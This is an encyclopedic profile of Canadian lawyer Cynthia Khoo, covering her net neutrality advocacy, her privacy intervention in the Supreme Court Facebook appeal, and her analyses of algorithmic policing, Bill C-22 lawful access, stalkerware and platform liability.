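# Cynthia Khoo: Canadian technology and human rights lawyer

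## Education, legal practice and research posts

Cynthia Khoo is a Canadian lawyer and researcher who works on technology and human rights. She focuses mainly on how digital technologies affect the privacy, equality and free expression of historically marginalized groups. She practises in Toronto through her own firm, Tekhnos Law, and is a fellow at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that researches digital surveillance and censorship. Her work has covered internet plan pricing, predictive policing software and the liability of companies for harm their systems cause.

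Published biographies give different titles for Khoo's position at the Citizen Lab. A University of Ottawa biography dated 3 October 2025 gives her title as "Senior Fellow", as do undated author notes at Policy Options and Lancaster House. The Citizen Lab's own profile, as of June 2026, lists her as a "research fellow" since 2018. "Research fellow" is the safer description because the lab is the better authority on its own titles and its profile is more recent, but her title at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

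Khoo filed a written argument at the Supreme Court of Canada under the name Tekhnos Law on 23 January 2026, and the court's docket still listed her at the firm in July. She may have suspended the practice when she took a post in Washington in 2021; if so, she has since revived it.

### Training and first years of practice

Khoo earned her law degree (J.D.) at the University of Victoria in British Columbia. She then appears to have articled (worked under supervision before admission to practice) in 2015 and 2016 at the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, an Ottawa organization that represents consumers before regulators. She joined the Ontario Bar and founded Tekhnos Law, a sole practice, probably in mid-2016. These dates are unconfirmed, but by November 2016 she was appearing before the federal telecommunications regulator as external counsel to OpenMedia, a Vancouver group that campaigns for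 open and affordable internet access.

The regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), was holding a hearing on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Many Canadian plans charged extra for data use above a monthly cap. The dispute was over zero-rating, a pricing practice in which a provider exempted chosen apps or services from that cap. In 2015 the CRTC had received two applications about the pricing practices of Vidéotron, a Quebec provider whose Unlimited Music offer exempted selected streaming services. Zero-rating appeals to customers because it gives them some data free. According to the CRTC's *Transcript, Hearing October 31, 2016* (2016), opponents argued that it let providers act as gatekeepers, favouring some applications and steering what subscribers chose.

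Khoo appeared on 3 November with three OpenMedia staff members. In their joint remarks, OpenMedia (2016) asked the CRTC to ban zero-rating and to reconsider whether data caps were legitimate. The second request went beyond the hearing's formal subject, but OpenMedia justified it by noting that zero-rating can exist only where data is capped. A provider that profits from exemptions therefore has a reason to keep caps low. The CRTC had accepted caps in 2009 as an economic tool for managing congestion, and OpenMedia argued that the hearing had undercut that rationale. Xplornet, a provider, had told the commissioners that its caps were foremost a marketing technique, and Sandvine, which makes traffic management equipment, had doubted that caps managed congestion effectively.

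Some of the supporting evidence was weaker. OpenMedia cited research that found a correlation between zero-rating and both lower data caps and higher prices across the OECD countries, but this didn't establish causation. It also pointed to KPN, a Dutch provider that doubled its data caps without raising prices under strict neutrality rules. According to the remarks, this cut the price of data to one-fifth of the previous year's, but doubling an allowance at a constant price only halves the price per gigabyte, so the change described can't fully explain that figure. The 56,000 Canadians OpenMedia counted as supporters had mostly signed its own petition, so the count is poor evidence of what Canadians in general thought, though it does show how many people the campaign could mobilize. The group had a more surprising ally in Rogers Communications, Canada's largest cable and mobile company, which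 also told the CRTC that such pricing made providers gatekeepers.

In its submission, OpenMedia asked for an *ex ante* rule, under which zero-rating would be unlawful unless a provider first obtained the CRTC's approval, case by case. Under the alternative, an *ex post* rule, a provider could launch an offer and wait for someone to complain. The group observed that an ordinary customer would find it much harder to assemble the evidence and law for a formal complaint against an internet company than to post a comment online. Prior approval would shift the risk to the companies that stood to gain from zero-rating.

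The commission's chair also asked the panel to explain how section 36 of the Telecommunications Act applied to zero-rating. That section bars a carrier from controlling the content it carries, or influencing its meaning or purpose, without the CRTC's approval. Khoo confirmed the undertaking on the record. OpenMedia's written answer began with how zero-rating interacts with data caps and what the CRTC had written about blocking in its 2009 traffic management policy. Section 36 already requires prior approval, so if it covered zero-rating, the *ex ante* rule would need no new principle.

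The CRTC's decision of 20 April 2017 gave OpenMedia much of what it wanted. According to a law firm's summary, Torys' *Net Neutrality is the General Rule* (2017), the framework requires providers to treat all traffic equally, both technically and economically, with limited exceptions. OpenMedia's *In significant win for citizens, CRTC framework prevents telecom providers from engaging* (2017) calls the result a significant win but describes a ruling that discourages selective zero-rating, which is milder than the ban OpenMedia had sought. The decision also left data caps in place, and the announcement quoted in CircleID's *Canada’s Telecom Regulator to Uphold and Strengthen Commitment to Net Neutrality* (2017) lists data allowances among the things on which providers should compete. It is impossible to measure how much of this is due to Khoo and her client, since academics, small providers,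 consumer groups and Rogers had all pressed in the same direction.

### Ottawa, the Citizen Lab and Georgetown

In 2018 Khoo took up research alongside her legal practice, becoming a fellow at the Citizen Lab, where she later co-wrote a 2020 report on algorithmic policing. Around 2018 she also began a master's degree in law (LL.M.) at the University of Ottawa, with a concentration in law and technology. She planned to focus on intermediary liability, which is a company's legal responsibility for what people do with its service when it carries, hosts or ranks their material. Setting the level of liability is difficult because a platform responsible for everything its users post has reason to delete lawful speech at the first complaint, while removing all responsibility may leave people whom users harass or defame with no practical remedy.

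This was a change of emphasis for Khoo, from net neutrality to what platforms owe the people their systems affect, which she examined in her graduate research and in later reports on stalkerware and online abuse. Supporters of net neutrality argue that an internet provider is a common carrier and should move traffic without regard to its content. That argument does not settle what social media platforms owe people, because platforms select and promote content as their ordinary business.

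During the degree, she also worked as junior counsel at the university's internet-law clinic, the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), and represented it as an intervener at the Supreme Court of Canada. Her Citizen Lab profile mentions "cases" without naming them, so it is unconfirmed which appeals they were and what the clinic argued.

From 2021 to 2024, Khoo was a senior associate at the Center on Privacy & Technology, a research and advocacy centre at Georgetown Law in Washington, D.C. She led its work on algorithmic discrimination and worker surveillance. According to Lancaster House, she also co-coordinated the centre's 2022 Color of Surveillance conference, on the monitoring and criminalization of abortion after the United States Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. She then returned to Canadian practice, where she made her best-documented appearance as counsel.

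### The Charter

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms has been part of Canada's constitution since 1982. It limits what legislatures, governments and police may do, and courts can strike down laws that breach it or exclude evidence obtained through a breach. Section 2(b) protects freedom of expression, section 8 protects against unreasonable search or seizure, and section 15 guarantees equality. The Charter does not directly bind private companies, and this gap shapes much of Khoo's work.

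Under section 1 of the Charter, a government may limit a right if it can justify the limit. Courts apply the Oakes test, named after a 1986 case. The government must show that it has a pressing objective, that the measure is rationally connected to that objective and impairs the right as little as reasonably possible, and that the benefits are in proportion to the harm. The minimal impairment step usually decides such cases. Bill C-34, a federal proposal, would keep people under sixteen from holding social media accounts. Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Why Bill C-34’s Social Media Ban for Kids Is Unconstitutional* (2026) accepts that protecting children online is a legitimate objective, but predicts that the ban would fail at minimal impairment because it is too broad and too loosely tied to the actual risks. That is one privacy lawyer's forecast, and no court has ruled on it.

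To decide whether section 8 applies, a court first asks whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in what police searched or obtained. Canadian courts treat this as a normative question about the privacy people ought to have in a free society. A government therefore couldn't abolish the right by announcing that it would read every email, as it could if the test depended only on whether people actually expected their email to be private.

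### Interveners, and the Facebook appeal

An intervener is a person or group that is not a party to a case but has the court's permission to make arguments in it. Civil liberties groups, legal clinics and regulators intervene because a Supreme Court ruling binds far more people than the parties. The practice has critics, as the title of *More than Busybodies* (2025) suggests. The Asper Centre, a constitutional rights centre at the University of Toronto, produced the report after lawyers who often act for such groups approached it in 2024 wanting a discussion of the state of interventions.

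Khoo acted for the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA), an intervener in the Supreme Court of Canada case *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, with co-counsel Mark Phillips of the Montreal firm Mouvement Légal. The docket lists her to deliver the BCCLA's oral argument. An order of 4 December 2025 admitted the BCCLA and six other interveners, and allowed each ten pages of written argument and five minutes of oral argument. They may not introduce evidence, raise new issues or take a position on who should win.

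The appeal arose from a personality quiz that Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, put on Facebook in November 2013. The quiz gave Kogan data about the people who installed it and their friends. He sold data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which used it to help clients target voters in the United States. Only 272 Canadians installed the quiz, but Facebook estimates that it may have exposed the data of more than 600,000. Canada's Privacy Commissioner concluded that Facebook had failed to obtain valid consent and to safeguard the data. The Federal Court dismissed the Commissioner's application in 2023. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2024 and granted the application in part, and Facebook appealed.

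Much of the case depends on section 6.1 of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal private-sector privacy statute. Under that section, consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect that the person would understand the "nature, purpose and consequences" of what a company does with the data. Khoo and Phillips focused on consequences, which they submitted the lower courts had not meaningfully addressed (*Factum of the Intervener, British Columbia Civil Liberties Association*, 2026).

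Their route to that point ran through section 8. The Charter does not bind Facebook, but the courts treat PIPEDA as quasi-constitutional, and four decades of search-and-seizure cases have produced principles for protecting privacy as technology changes. The factum applies three of them to consent:

- The standard is normative, so what matters is the protection people ought to have from a large social media company, whatever Facebook believes its users expect.
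- Courts must take account of "modern technological realities". Here that means the trade linking platforms to data brokers, surveillance vendors and the police, who may buy or obtain commercially collected data without a warrant.
- Courts reject "risk analysis", the idea that people who share information accept the risk of wherever it goes next. Telling friends something on Facebook is therefore no consent to its disclosure to unknown app developers.

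The factum concludes from these that a company in Facebook's position must explicitly tell users about all potential material consequences of disclosure, and that this burden should rise with the company's size, its market dominance, the extent of its dealings with third parties and the sensitivity of the data. A general warning that others may pass on what a user posts would not be enough, because it does not tell the user that a third party might infer a health condition or psychological state from the data. If a company cannot get valid consent for a feature, it can comply by shutting the feature down.

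There is some authority for borrowing from section 8. The BCCLA relied on *R. v. Jarvis*, a 2019 decision in which the Supreme Court used section 8 cases to interpret a statute. But *Jarvis* concerned voyeurism, an offence whose text refers to a reasonable expectation of privacy. Section 6.1 instead concerns what a user would reasonably understand, so the court could accept the general approach and still find that it settles little about the wording of a consent notice. A notice that lists every material consequence could also become as long, and as little read, as the policies it replaces. The factum rightly calls for clear and specific notices, but it offers little on how a company should reconcile brevity with completeness.

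The court heard the appeal on 19 March 2026 and reserved judgment, according to a same-day report by CIPPIC (2026), Khoo's former clinic and another of the seven interveners. The case still appeared to be undecided on 26 October, when a Canadian Privacy Law Blog post referred to the arguments the Commissioner "has been making" before the court. According to the post, those arguments are a little hard to reconcile with the Commissioner's new children's privacy code, because the code accepts that meaningful consent depends on an individual's capacity.

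## Limits on algorithmic policing and state surveillance

The Charter binds police and governments directly, so Khoo's work on state surveillance can rely on section 8 itself, whereas the Facebook appeal had to borrow from it. Most of this work is in two documents she wrote with Kate Robertson, a legal researcher at the Citizen Lab. A 2020 report covers algorithmic policing, meaning police use of software that automates surveillance or draws inferences from large data sets, including predictions of crime. A 2026 submission to Parliament covers lawful access, the legal powers by which police and intelligence agencies obtain communications and data from service providers.

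### What police were using in 2020

In September 2020 the Citizen Lab and the University of Toronto's International Human Rights Program published *To Surveil and Predict* (2020), by Robertson, Khoo and Yolanda Song. The authors interviewed police representatives and members of affected communities, and sent freedom of information requests to police forces. The requests yielded little because many forces claimed privilege, others produced no records, and some wanted fees that the authors called exorbitant. In a fact sheet on the findings, the Citizen Lab (2020) cautioned that a force might have tools the authors could not confirm.

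The report divides the technology into three categories. Location-focused tools search past police data for patterns to forecast where and when crime may occur. Person-focused tools estimate how likely an individual is to be involved in crime. Algorithmic surveillance tools, such as facial recognition and automated licence plate readers, collect and match data on a scale that officers could not manage by hand, but do not necessarily make predictions.

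A companion guide, the Citizen Lab's *Algorithmic Policing in Canada Explained*, gives the findings for four cities as they stood in 2020:

- Vancouver police used GeoDASH, a location-focused system that picked the six areas of the city where a break-in was most likely during a given two-hour period.
- Saskatoon police had formed a predictive analytics lab with the University of Saskatchewan and the provincial government. Its first project tried to identify potential victims, such as missing youth, but the lab planned to extend its work to repeat and violent offenders.
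- Calgary police used Palantir Gotham, a product for combining data sources, though not its predictive functions. They stored people's relationships, religious affiliation and dealings with police in it. They also used software to map social networks.
- Toronto police had software capable of location-based prediction, but no immediate plans to use it that way.

Calgary and Toronto police both used facial recognition to compare images of unidentified people with mug shots. Clearview AI, an American company, offered searches of a much broader collection of three billion photographs, which it had copied from the internet without the consent of the people in them. In February 2020 it emerged that several Canadian police forces had used or tested its product. *To Surveil and Predict* concluded that Canadian police had been cautious about predictive tools but had adopted surveillance tools, especially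 facial recognition, with too little regard for rights.

In their submission *(Un)forced Errors*, Khoo, Israel and Robertson (2026) cite press reports that Montréal police can now monitor people in real time with AI, and that Edmonton police have been testing body cameras with facial recognition. According to *AI & Policing*, an undated national overview, forces across the country are using or exploring both facial recognition and location-based prediction, and Canada has no AI-specific legislation to govern these tools. "Using or exploring" could include forces that have only considered the technology, so the overview does not establish how common prediction is. It is unconfirmed whether Vancouver still uses GeoDASH or whether Saskatoon's lab began the offender projects it had planned.

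### Privacy, expression and assembly

The privacy argument begins with how software changes what police can do with information they already hold. Police take a mug shot to identify one suspect, but once facial recognition can search the whole collection, everyone in it becomes a possible match in every later investigation. Combining licence plate scans, social media posts and old reports can similarly reveal a routine or a circle of friends that no single record would. The authors argue that people keep some reasonable expectation of privacy in public and online spaces under section 8 of the Charter, and that Canadian law lacks clear enough safeguards to protect it.

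*To Surveil and Predict* argues that facial recognition differs from an officer watching a street, which police have always been free to do, because of its scale and because it identifies people. Passers-by expect strangers to see them, but they don't expect the state to name them and log their movements. This argument is persuasive for a system that scans everybody, but less so for a search that compares one suspect's image with lawfully held mug shots. The stronger objections to such a search concern its accuracy and who is in the database.

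The authors also wrote that the Ontario Provincial Police and Waterloo's regional force "may" be unlawfully intercepting private messages through a tool for investigating child exploitation in online chat rooms. They raised this as a legal concern about a secretive tool and did not find that either force had broken the law.

Surveillance can also discourage people from exercising their freedoms of expression, peaceful assembly and association. People who rely on the anonymity of a crowd may stay home from a demonstration if police can identify everyone present. *To Surveil and Predict* points to social media monitoring tools linked to police surveillance of protests for Indigenous rights and racial justice. Community representatives interviewed for the report said they feared a chilling effect on such activism. The interviews could not measure how many people had stopped speaking out or attending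 protests because of that fear.

### Equality and the feedback loop

Police records reflect where officers patrolled as well as where crime happened. If a force has patrolled Black or Indigenous neighbourhoods more heavily, its data will contain more offences from those neighbourhoods, and software trained on the data will rate them as riskier. Khoo and her co-authors therefore thought it "in all likelihood, impossible" to draw unbiased inferences from historic police data. They based their equality argument on this effect, since a tool can burden one racial group more than another without using race as an input.

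A hypothetical example shows how the loop works. Two districts each have 100 offences a year, and police record offences in proportion to their patrols. District A gets 60% of the patrols and District B gets 40%, so police record 60 offences in A and 40 in B. Recorded crime is therefore 50% higher in A, although both districts have the same number of offences. If commanders allocate the next year's patrols in proportion to those records, they will repeat the 60–40 split and get the same figures, so the original bias persists and each year's data appear to confirm it. If they treat A as a "hot spot" and send 80% of patrols there, police will record 80 offences in A and 20 in B. The recorded gap triples from 20 offences to 60, with no change in behaviour in either district.

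In the example, police discover offences only by patrolling. That is roughly true of drug possession, but much less true of burglary, which victims usually report. GeoDASH forecast break-ins, so this loop probably distorted its data less than one would expect from the general argument. Victims in some neighbourhoods may still be less willing to call the police, which would bias the records in a different way.

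Vancouver police also told the researchers that they had built in protections, including zones excluded from the forecasts and meetings with the force's community policing unit. They strongly opposed person-focused prediction and regarded American programs as cautionary tales. Saskatoon's lab had kept development in-house so that a vendor's secrecy would not hinder outside review. These measures are sensible, but the descriptions of them come from the forces themselves. *To Surveil and Predict* calls for independent validation before such systems are used, which would test whether the safeguards work.

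### Why a forecast cannot justify a detention

The report's strongest argument is about liberty. Police can detain someone for investigation only if they have grounds that concern that person, but a forecast gives a probability for a place or a group.

Suppose a system correctly predicts a break-in on a certain block within two hours, and 200 people, including the burglar, pass through the block in that time. An officer who stops one of them based only on the forecast has a 1 in 200 chance of stopping the burglar. The forecast gives the officer no reason to suspect any of the other 199. A more accurate system would not help, because the forecast contains no information about which person is the burglar.

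Person-focused tools also have this problem, even though they name someone, because the score is based on how other people with similar characteristics behaved. If one in ten people with a given profile commits another offence, an officer cannot tell from the score whether a particular person with that profile will do so.

Police could fairly respond that human suspicion also relies on generalizations, including an officer's experience of what burglars tend to do. *To Surveil and Predict* deals with this reasonably well by asking whether police would have detained the person without the prediction, all else being equal. If an officer sees someone forcing a window, that conduct justifies the stop whether or not the block was on a list. If only the list made the difference, the detention may breach the Charter. Under this test, police can still use forecasts to decide where to send patrols,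 though officers who have been told to expect crime may then read ordinary behaviour as suspicious.

### Moratoriums, an inquiry and three tests

The Logic's *Research group calls for pause on emerging use of algorithmic policing* reported the authors' proposal as a halt until a judicial inquiry was complete. The recommendations were more specific. A moratorium suspends a technology until stated conditions are met, and Robertson, Khoo and Song proposed two with different conditions:

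- Governments should suspend police use of technology that processes historic mass police data sets, until a judicial inquiry convened by the federal government has reviewed the practice.
- Governments should also suspend any algorithmic policing technology that fails tests of reliability, necessity and proportionality.

The report called for police to disclose immediately which tools they were using, developing or buying, so that the public could debate them. It recommended that provinces require impact assessments and independent scientific validation before use, along with annual public reports. Police would need a judge's permission before using algorithmic surveillance at public gatherings or online, and could not rely on algorithmic predictions to justify interfering with someone's liberty. Governments and police would also have to consult outside experts, including people from the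 communities most affected, before adopting a tool.

The case for suspending police use is stronger for some tools than for others. A system that finds missing young people could do good, and the summary of the recommendations does not account for what would be lost by suspending it. But a police force that cannot show its system is reliable also lacks good evidence that it helps. The federal government does not appear to have called the inquiry.

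### Bill C-22 and compelled surveillance capabilities

Six years later, Khoo addressed state surveillance again in a submission on Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, which reintroduced two parts of the 2025 Strong Borders Act with changes. She, Robertson and Tamir Israel of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sent the submission to a House of Commons committee on 2 June 2026. They asked MPs to withdraw all of Part 2 and to suspend study of Part 1 until the government explained its plans for sharing data with other countries.

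Part 2 would let the cabinet or the public safety minister require companies to build the technical means for police to use their existing powers. The bill's definition of an "electronic service provider" is broad enough to include a library or a fast-food chain that offers Wi-Fi. Khoo and colleagues write that an email company might have to build a tool that resets a target's password, gives police the new one and later restores the original unnoticed. A messaging service might have to add hidden accounts to group chats. They drew several of their examples from Australian government guidance. The examples show what the bill's wording could allow, but Ottawa has announced no plan to order such measures.

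Police would still need a court order to use a capability against someone. The authors reply that the capability is itself dangerous, because anyone who breaks into it gets the same access. They cite Salt Typhoon, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, which exploited wiretapping systems that American law had required.

The government denies that the bill requires backdoors. According to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), a report by the news site anoni.net, Public Safety Canada says in its briefing notes that providers may decline a requirement that would introduce a "systemic vulnerability". Khoo and colleagues found a significant gap in that protection. In the June text, it covered only weaknesses in the provider's own service, so a Wi-Fi network operator could not invoke it if ordered to develop a way to put spyware on phones that connect to the network.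 The general assurance in the briefing notes does not address this reading of the text.

### Metadata and section 8

The bill would also let the government order companies to keep metadata, such as the time, location and participants of a communication. It excludes the content of messages, web browsing history and social media activity. The version that Khoo and colleagues criticized allowed retention for up to a year. The House later cut the limit to six months, according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026).

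They argue under section 8 that forcing a company to keep information it would otherwise discard, so that the state can obtain it later, amounts to a seizure. A seizure without a judge's prior authorization is presumptively unreasonable, and under the bill the cabinet or a minister would impose the requirement without one. At present, police need a judge's order to make a company preserve, for 90 days, data it already holds about a specific person. The bill would allow retention for every customer, most of whom are not suspected of anything.

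A court would examine the first step of the argument most closely. That step relies on *R. v. Laroche*, a 2002 Supreme Court decision that treated an order restraining the use of property as a seizure, but that order concerned particular property in a particular investigation. A closer precedent is *R. v. Khairullah*, a 2025 decision in which an Alberta judge found that a provincial law requiring businesses to keep personal information for police engaged section 8 and was unreasonable. That trial-level decision does not bind the Supreme Court. The European Union's highest court has repeatedly rejected indiscriminate retention, which may persuade Canadian judges but does not bind them. The shorter limit makes the measure less intrusive but does not answer the objection, since six months is still twice the present period and the measure still covers everyone.

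The Intelligence Commissioner, who reviews certain national security decisions, would have to approve a minister's order before it took effect, and courts could review the cabinet's regulations. Khoo and colleagues object that these independent reviewers ask only whether a decision was reasonable, whereas a judge hearing a warrant application weighs the competing interests afresh.

### "Publicly available" information and Clearview AI

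Under another clause, police need no warrant to obtain and act on information "available to the public". The Department of Justice says this is because "a person will usually have no reasonable expectation of privacy in it". Khoo and colleagues think this misstates the law. The Supreme Court looks at all the circumstances to decide whether an expectation of privacy is reasonable. In *Jarvis*, the voyeurism case that Khoo also used in the Facebook appeal, it held that people do not automatically lose that expectation by being in a public place.

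In 2021, Canadian privacy commissioners found that Clearview AI had illegally copied photographs that anyone could see online. If "available to the public" covers whatever a company has scraped or offers for sale, police could obtain such illegally collected information without a warrant. The authors compare this to buying a way around the Constitution. They asked Parliament to delete the clause or, failing that, to exclude from it unlawfully collected information, commercially available information and anything in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy.

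The government's word "usually" does allow for exceptions, and a court could read the clause as confirming only what police may already do, in which case, as the authors say, Parliament does not need it. Their concern is more convincing as a point about daily police work than as a prediction about the courts. An officer is likely to take a broad permission in the Criminal Code at face value, and a search that leads to no charge will seldom come before a judge.

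### Sharing data with the United States

In February 2025, before the bill appeared, *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* (Khoo and Robertson, 2025) examined a possible agreement between Canada and the United States under the CLOUD Act, an American statute. The two countries have been negotiating the agreement since 2022. It would let American police demand data directly from Canadian providers without going through a Canadian court, and would give Canadian police similar access to American companies. It is meant to replace requests under mutual legal assistance treaties, which officials consider too slow.

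Their main objection is that the two constitutions protect different things. Under the American "third-party doctrine", people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Canadian courts rejected that approach decades ago, so an agreement could expose records in Canada that Canadian police would need a warrant to obtain. It could also help prosecute conduct that is legal in Canada. The existing agreements with Britain and Australia cover crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, a threshold met by providing an abortion in Mississippi, which carries up to ten. Those agreements prohibit discriminatory targeting but give no right to a remedy to people whose data police obtain. Khoo and Robertson acknowledge that parts of their analysis are educated guesses, because Canada's draft is not public.

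In 2026 Khoo and her co-authors argued that C-22 was preparing the ground for such arrangements. The evidence is good for one treaty, the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. The bill would give Canadian companies the same deadlines as the treaty for complying with foreign orders, 20 days for subscriber information and 45 days for transmission data, and Justice officials had acknowledged the connection when they presented the earlier bill. The link to the CLOUD Act is more of an inference. It relies on American pressure to pass the reforms and on the bill's lower threshold for identifying subscribers, reasonable suspicion instead of reasonable belief. The government defends the bill by saying that Canadian judges would still supervise access. Khoo and her colleagues reply that a CLOUD Act agreement could remove that supervision.

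In Policy Options (2026), Khoo urged Ottawa to decline an agreement altogether. She noted that even if the United States could target only its own citizens and residents, it would still collect the messages of Canadians who had written to them.

Richard Salgado takes nearly the opposite view of the agreement. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Canada’s Surveillance Push Could Jeopardize a Key U.S.- Canada CLOUD Act Agreement*, he argues that Canadian investigators' most pressing problem is getting evidence held by American companies, and that an agreement is the tool they need most. Khoo has written little about other ways to solve that problem. But like Khoo, Salgado opposes the compelled surveillance capabilities in Part 2 of the bill, because he thinks their threat to cybersecurity could make Canada lose the agreement.

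### The bill in Parliament

The House passed C-22 on 18 June 2026, about two weeks after the submission. Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026) records that MPs completed the committee stage, report stage and third reading that day, with a 30-minute cap on the committee's clause-by-clause review.

Senators spent longer on the bill. Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor and critic of the bill, writes in *No Compromise* (2026) that police groups told senators to pass it without further change and rejected a requirement that obligations be "necessary and proportionate". The Senate committee added the requirement anyway and tightened the definition of a systemic vulnerability, Geist reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026). It defeated a proposal to limit retention to metadata that companies already collect.

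The full Senate passed the amended bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions, after rejecting a further safeguard for encryption. During the debate, Senator Pierre Dalphond asked why Canada should demand less of Apple or Signal than the United States does, since the bill's decryption clause follows an American statute (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). Geist answers that the American law excludes messaging services.

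The bill has gone back to the House, which must decide whether to accept the changes. The government opposed the "necessary and proportionate" amendment, the one closest to what Khoo and her co-authors had asked for. The amendment requires only that the cabinet and the minister be satisfied that an obligation is necessary and proportionate, whereas their submission called for reasonable grounds to believe so, a link to a serious offence or national security, and authorization by the Federal Court.

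## Company liability for harm from platforms and AI

The Charter does not bind private companies, so Khoo turns to other law when their products cause harm. She mainly uses human rights statutes, which prohibit discrimination by businesses as well as governments, and negligence law, which makes people and companies pay for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. She has used them to analyse spyware makers, social media platforms and systems that behave in ways their designers did not predict.

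### Stalkerware

Stalkerware is spyware that people install on their partners' phones and that can covertly report what the partners do there. Responsible Data's *Data Protection Stories*, which includes an interview with Khoo, gives FlexiSPY and Hoverwatch as examples. It adds that abusers often repurpose apps meant for monitoring children or employees.

In *Installing Fear*, Khoo, Robertson and Deibert (2019) examined the legal liability of companies that make and sell spyware, as well as that of the abusers who use it. According to the Citizen Lab's summary, they found that making and selling spyware likely breaches both criminal law and the product liability rules on dangerous or defective design. The finding was tentative because Canadian courts, legislators and regulators had not yet looked closely at the question.

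The Criminal Code prohibits selling a device if the seller knows that its design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting private communications. Some companies advertise their apps as a way to catch a cheating spouse, according to the University of Toronto, and the prohibition fits those apps. It fits child-tracking apps less well, even though an abuser can use them in the same way.

Product liability may reach further, because the victim need not have bought the app. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) explains that product liability in Canada is an offshoot of negligence, and that a manufacturer's duty extends to anyone who may come into contact with the product. The victim would still have to show that the design was defective, even though the app worked as its maker intended, and that the company should be liable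 for what her partner chose to do with it.

Canadian courts have ruled differently on product misuse. The institute, a law reform body, cites one case in which a court held a manufacturer liable for not taking cheap precautions against an obvious misuse. In another case it cites, a court found that reckless misuse, contrary to the instructions, was unforeseeable. Spying on a partner is such a familiar misuse of tracking software that it seems closer to the first case. A permanent icon on the monitored phone would be a cheap precaution.

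Khoo and her co-authors also reviewed privacy law, the emerging tort of harassment, ethical codes in the technology industry and resistance by its workers. The university's account of the Toronto Star's coverage attributes the rarity of remedies to a lack of knowledge among judges, lawyers and police, which a new offence would do little to fix.

### Abuse on social media platforms

Platforms are harder to hold liable than spyware makers because their users commit the abuse. In *Deplatforming Misogyny*, a report for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), a Canadian equality rights organization, Khoo (2021) asked when a platform should still be responsible. The report is about technology-facilitated gender-based violence, which includes threats, stalking and sharing intimate images without consent. Khoo told National Magazine, which covers the legal profession, that platforms play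 enough of a role in this abuse to justify some accountability or liability.

Canadian law had no form of platform liability specific to such abuse. Courts were generally reluctant to hold an intermediary responsible for what users said, but a platform could be liable for defamation if it knew about a particular post and did nothing. Under the Copyright Act, a service could also be liable for "enabling" infringement if it met a six-factor test. Khoo thought more general laws might apply too, though many were untested against platforms. For instance, if a platform's design exposed marginalized groups to disproportionate abuse, a human rights tribunal might treat this as discrimination in providing a service.

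Khoo made 14 recommendations to the federal government. The main ones on liability and enforcement were:

- Parliament should create a specialist regulator that could issue binding orders to platforms, help the people they had harmed, and fund research and training. It could not pass information to police without the victim's informed consent.
- Victims should be able to have clearly defined material, such as intimate images shared without consent, removed immediately without a court order.
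- Parliament should adapt the copyright "enabler" rule to platforms that exist mainly to host or encourage abuse.
- Platforms should disclose how they moderate content and with what results, and let users contest decisions to remove a post or leave it up.

The recommendations exclude internet service providers, which is consistent with Khoo's earlier work on net neutrality.

Her enabler proposal has two versions. In one, a platform would be liable for the underlying offence as if the platform itself had spoken. In the other, it could be liable even when no individual user was, because many lawful acts had together produced a systemic harm. The second version is much harder to apply, because a moderator can check a single post against a legal definition, but it is unclear how many lawful posts would make a platform liable or which of them it should remove. Khoo suggested starting with intimate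 images and speech already illegal as hate speech, as the clearest cases.

### The free-expression objection

Because liability gives platforms a reason to delete lawful speech, the government may have to justify a statute that imposes it under the Charter.

Khoo replied that the Charter does not rank expression above equality, and that protecting equality can justify proportionate limits on speech. She also argued that abuse suppresses expression. Women commonly respond to it by posting less, avoiding certain subjects or leaving a platform, so a policy of leaving everything up also reduces speech.

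She took the risk of wrongful removal seriously. Powerful people have used defamation law to silence survivors of sexual assault, and abusive users have exploited reporting tools to shut down their targets' accounts. To limit that risk, she proposed narrow definitions and an appeal to the regulator, open to both the person complaining and the person who wrote the post.

According to the research Khoo reviewed, Germany's 2017 law on social media enforcement, known as NetzDG, did not cause the mass spike in wrongful removals that critics had feared. But there was too little data to tell whether it had reduced hate speech.

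Her reply is most persuasive for intimate images. The law already prohibits sharing them without consent, they have little value to public debate, and a delay of even a few days can make removal pointless. It is less persuasive for "everyday" harassment that falls short of any legal threshold, because the regulator would have to judge tone and context, and an appeal after removal could come too late for a post about current events.

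The federal government has since taken up part of the approach. Bill C-34, which also contains the proposed social media ban for people under sixteen, would reintroduce a regulated duty for platforms to act responsibly, according to *Unleashing the Trolls* (Geist, 2026). Geist also describes an Ontario decision that extended the tort of internet harassment to people with large audiences who encourage their followers to attack someone. The decision helps with the online mobbing Khoo described in 2021, but it makes the instigator liable and does not change the platform's own liability.

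### Emergent systemic harm

Khoo's master's research concerned harm without an easily identifiable instigator, unlike the harm caused when an influencer sends followers after someone. The research produced "Missing the Unintended Forest despite the Deliberately Planted Trees", a paper for We Robot 2020, an annual conference on robotics, law and policy. The paper won the conference's first Ian R. Kerr Robotnik Memorial Award for the best paper by an emerging scholar, according to We Robot's *Cynthia Khoo Will Lead Discussion of the Problems With Liability*.

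In the abstract of a talk for the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society (2020), Khoo defined emergent systemic harm as "systemic harm which emerged unexpectedly from a complex system". The system's components may not raise legal or ethical concerns in isolation, or give any sign of the harm to come, but together they produce a result "more than the sum of the system's parts". She argued that when a historically marginalized community suffers such harm, a broader and more intersectional reading of negligence may give its members grounds to sue.

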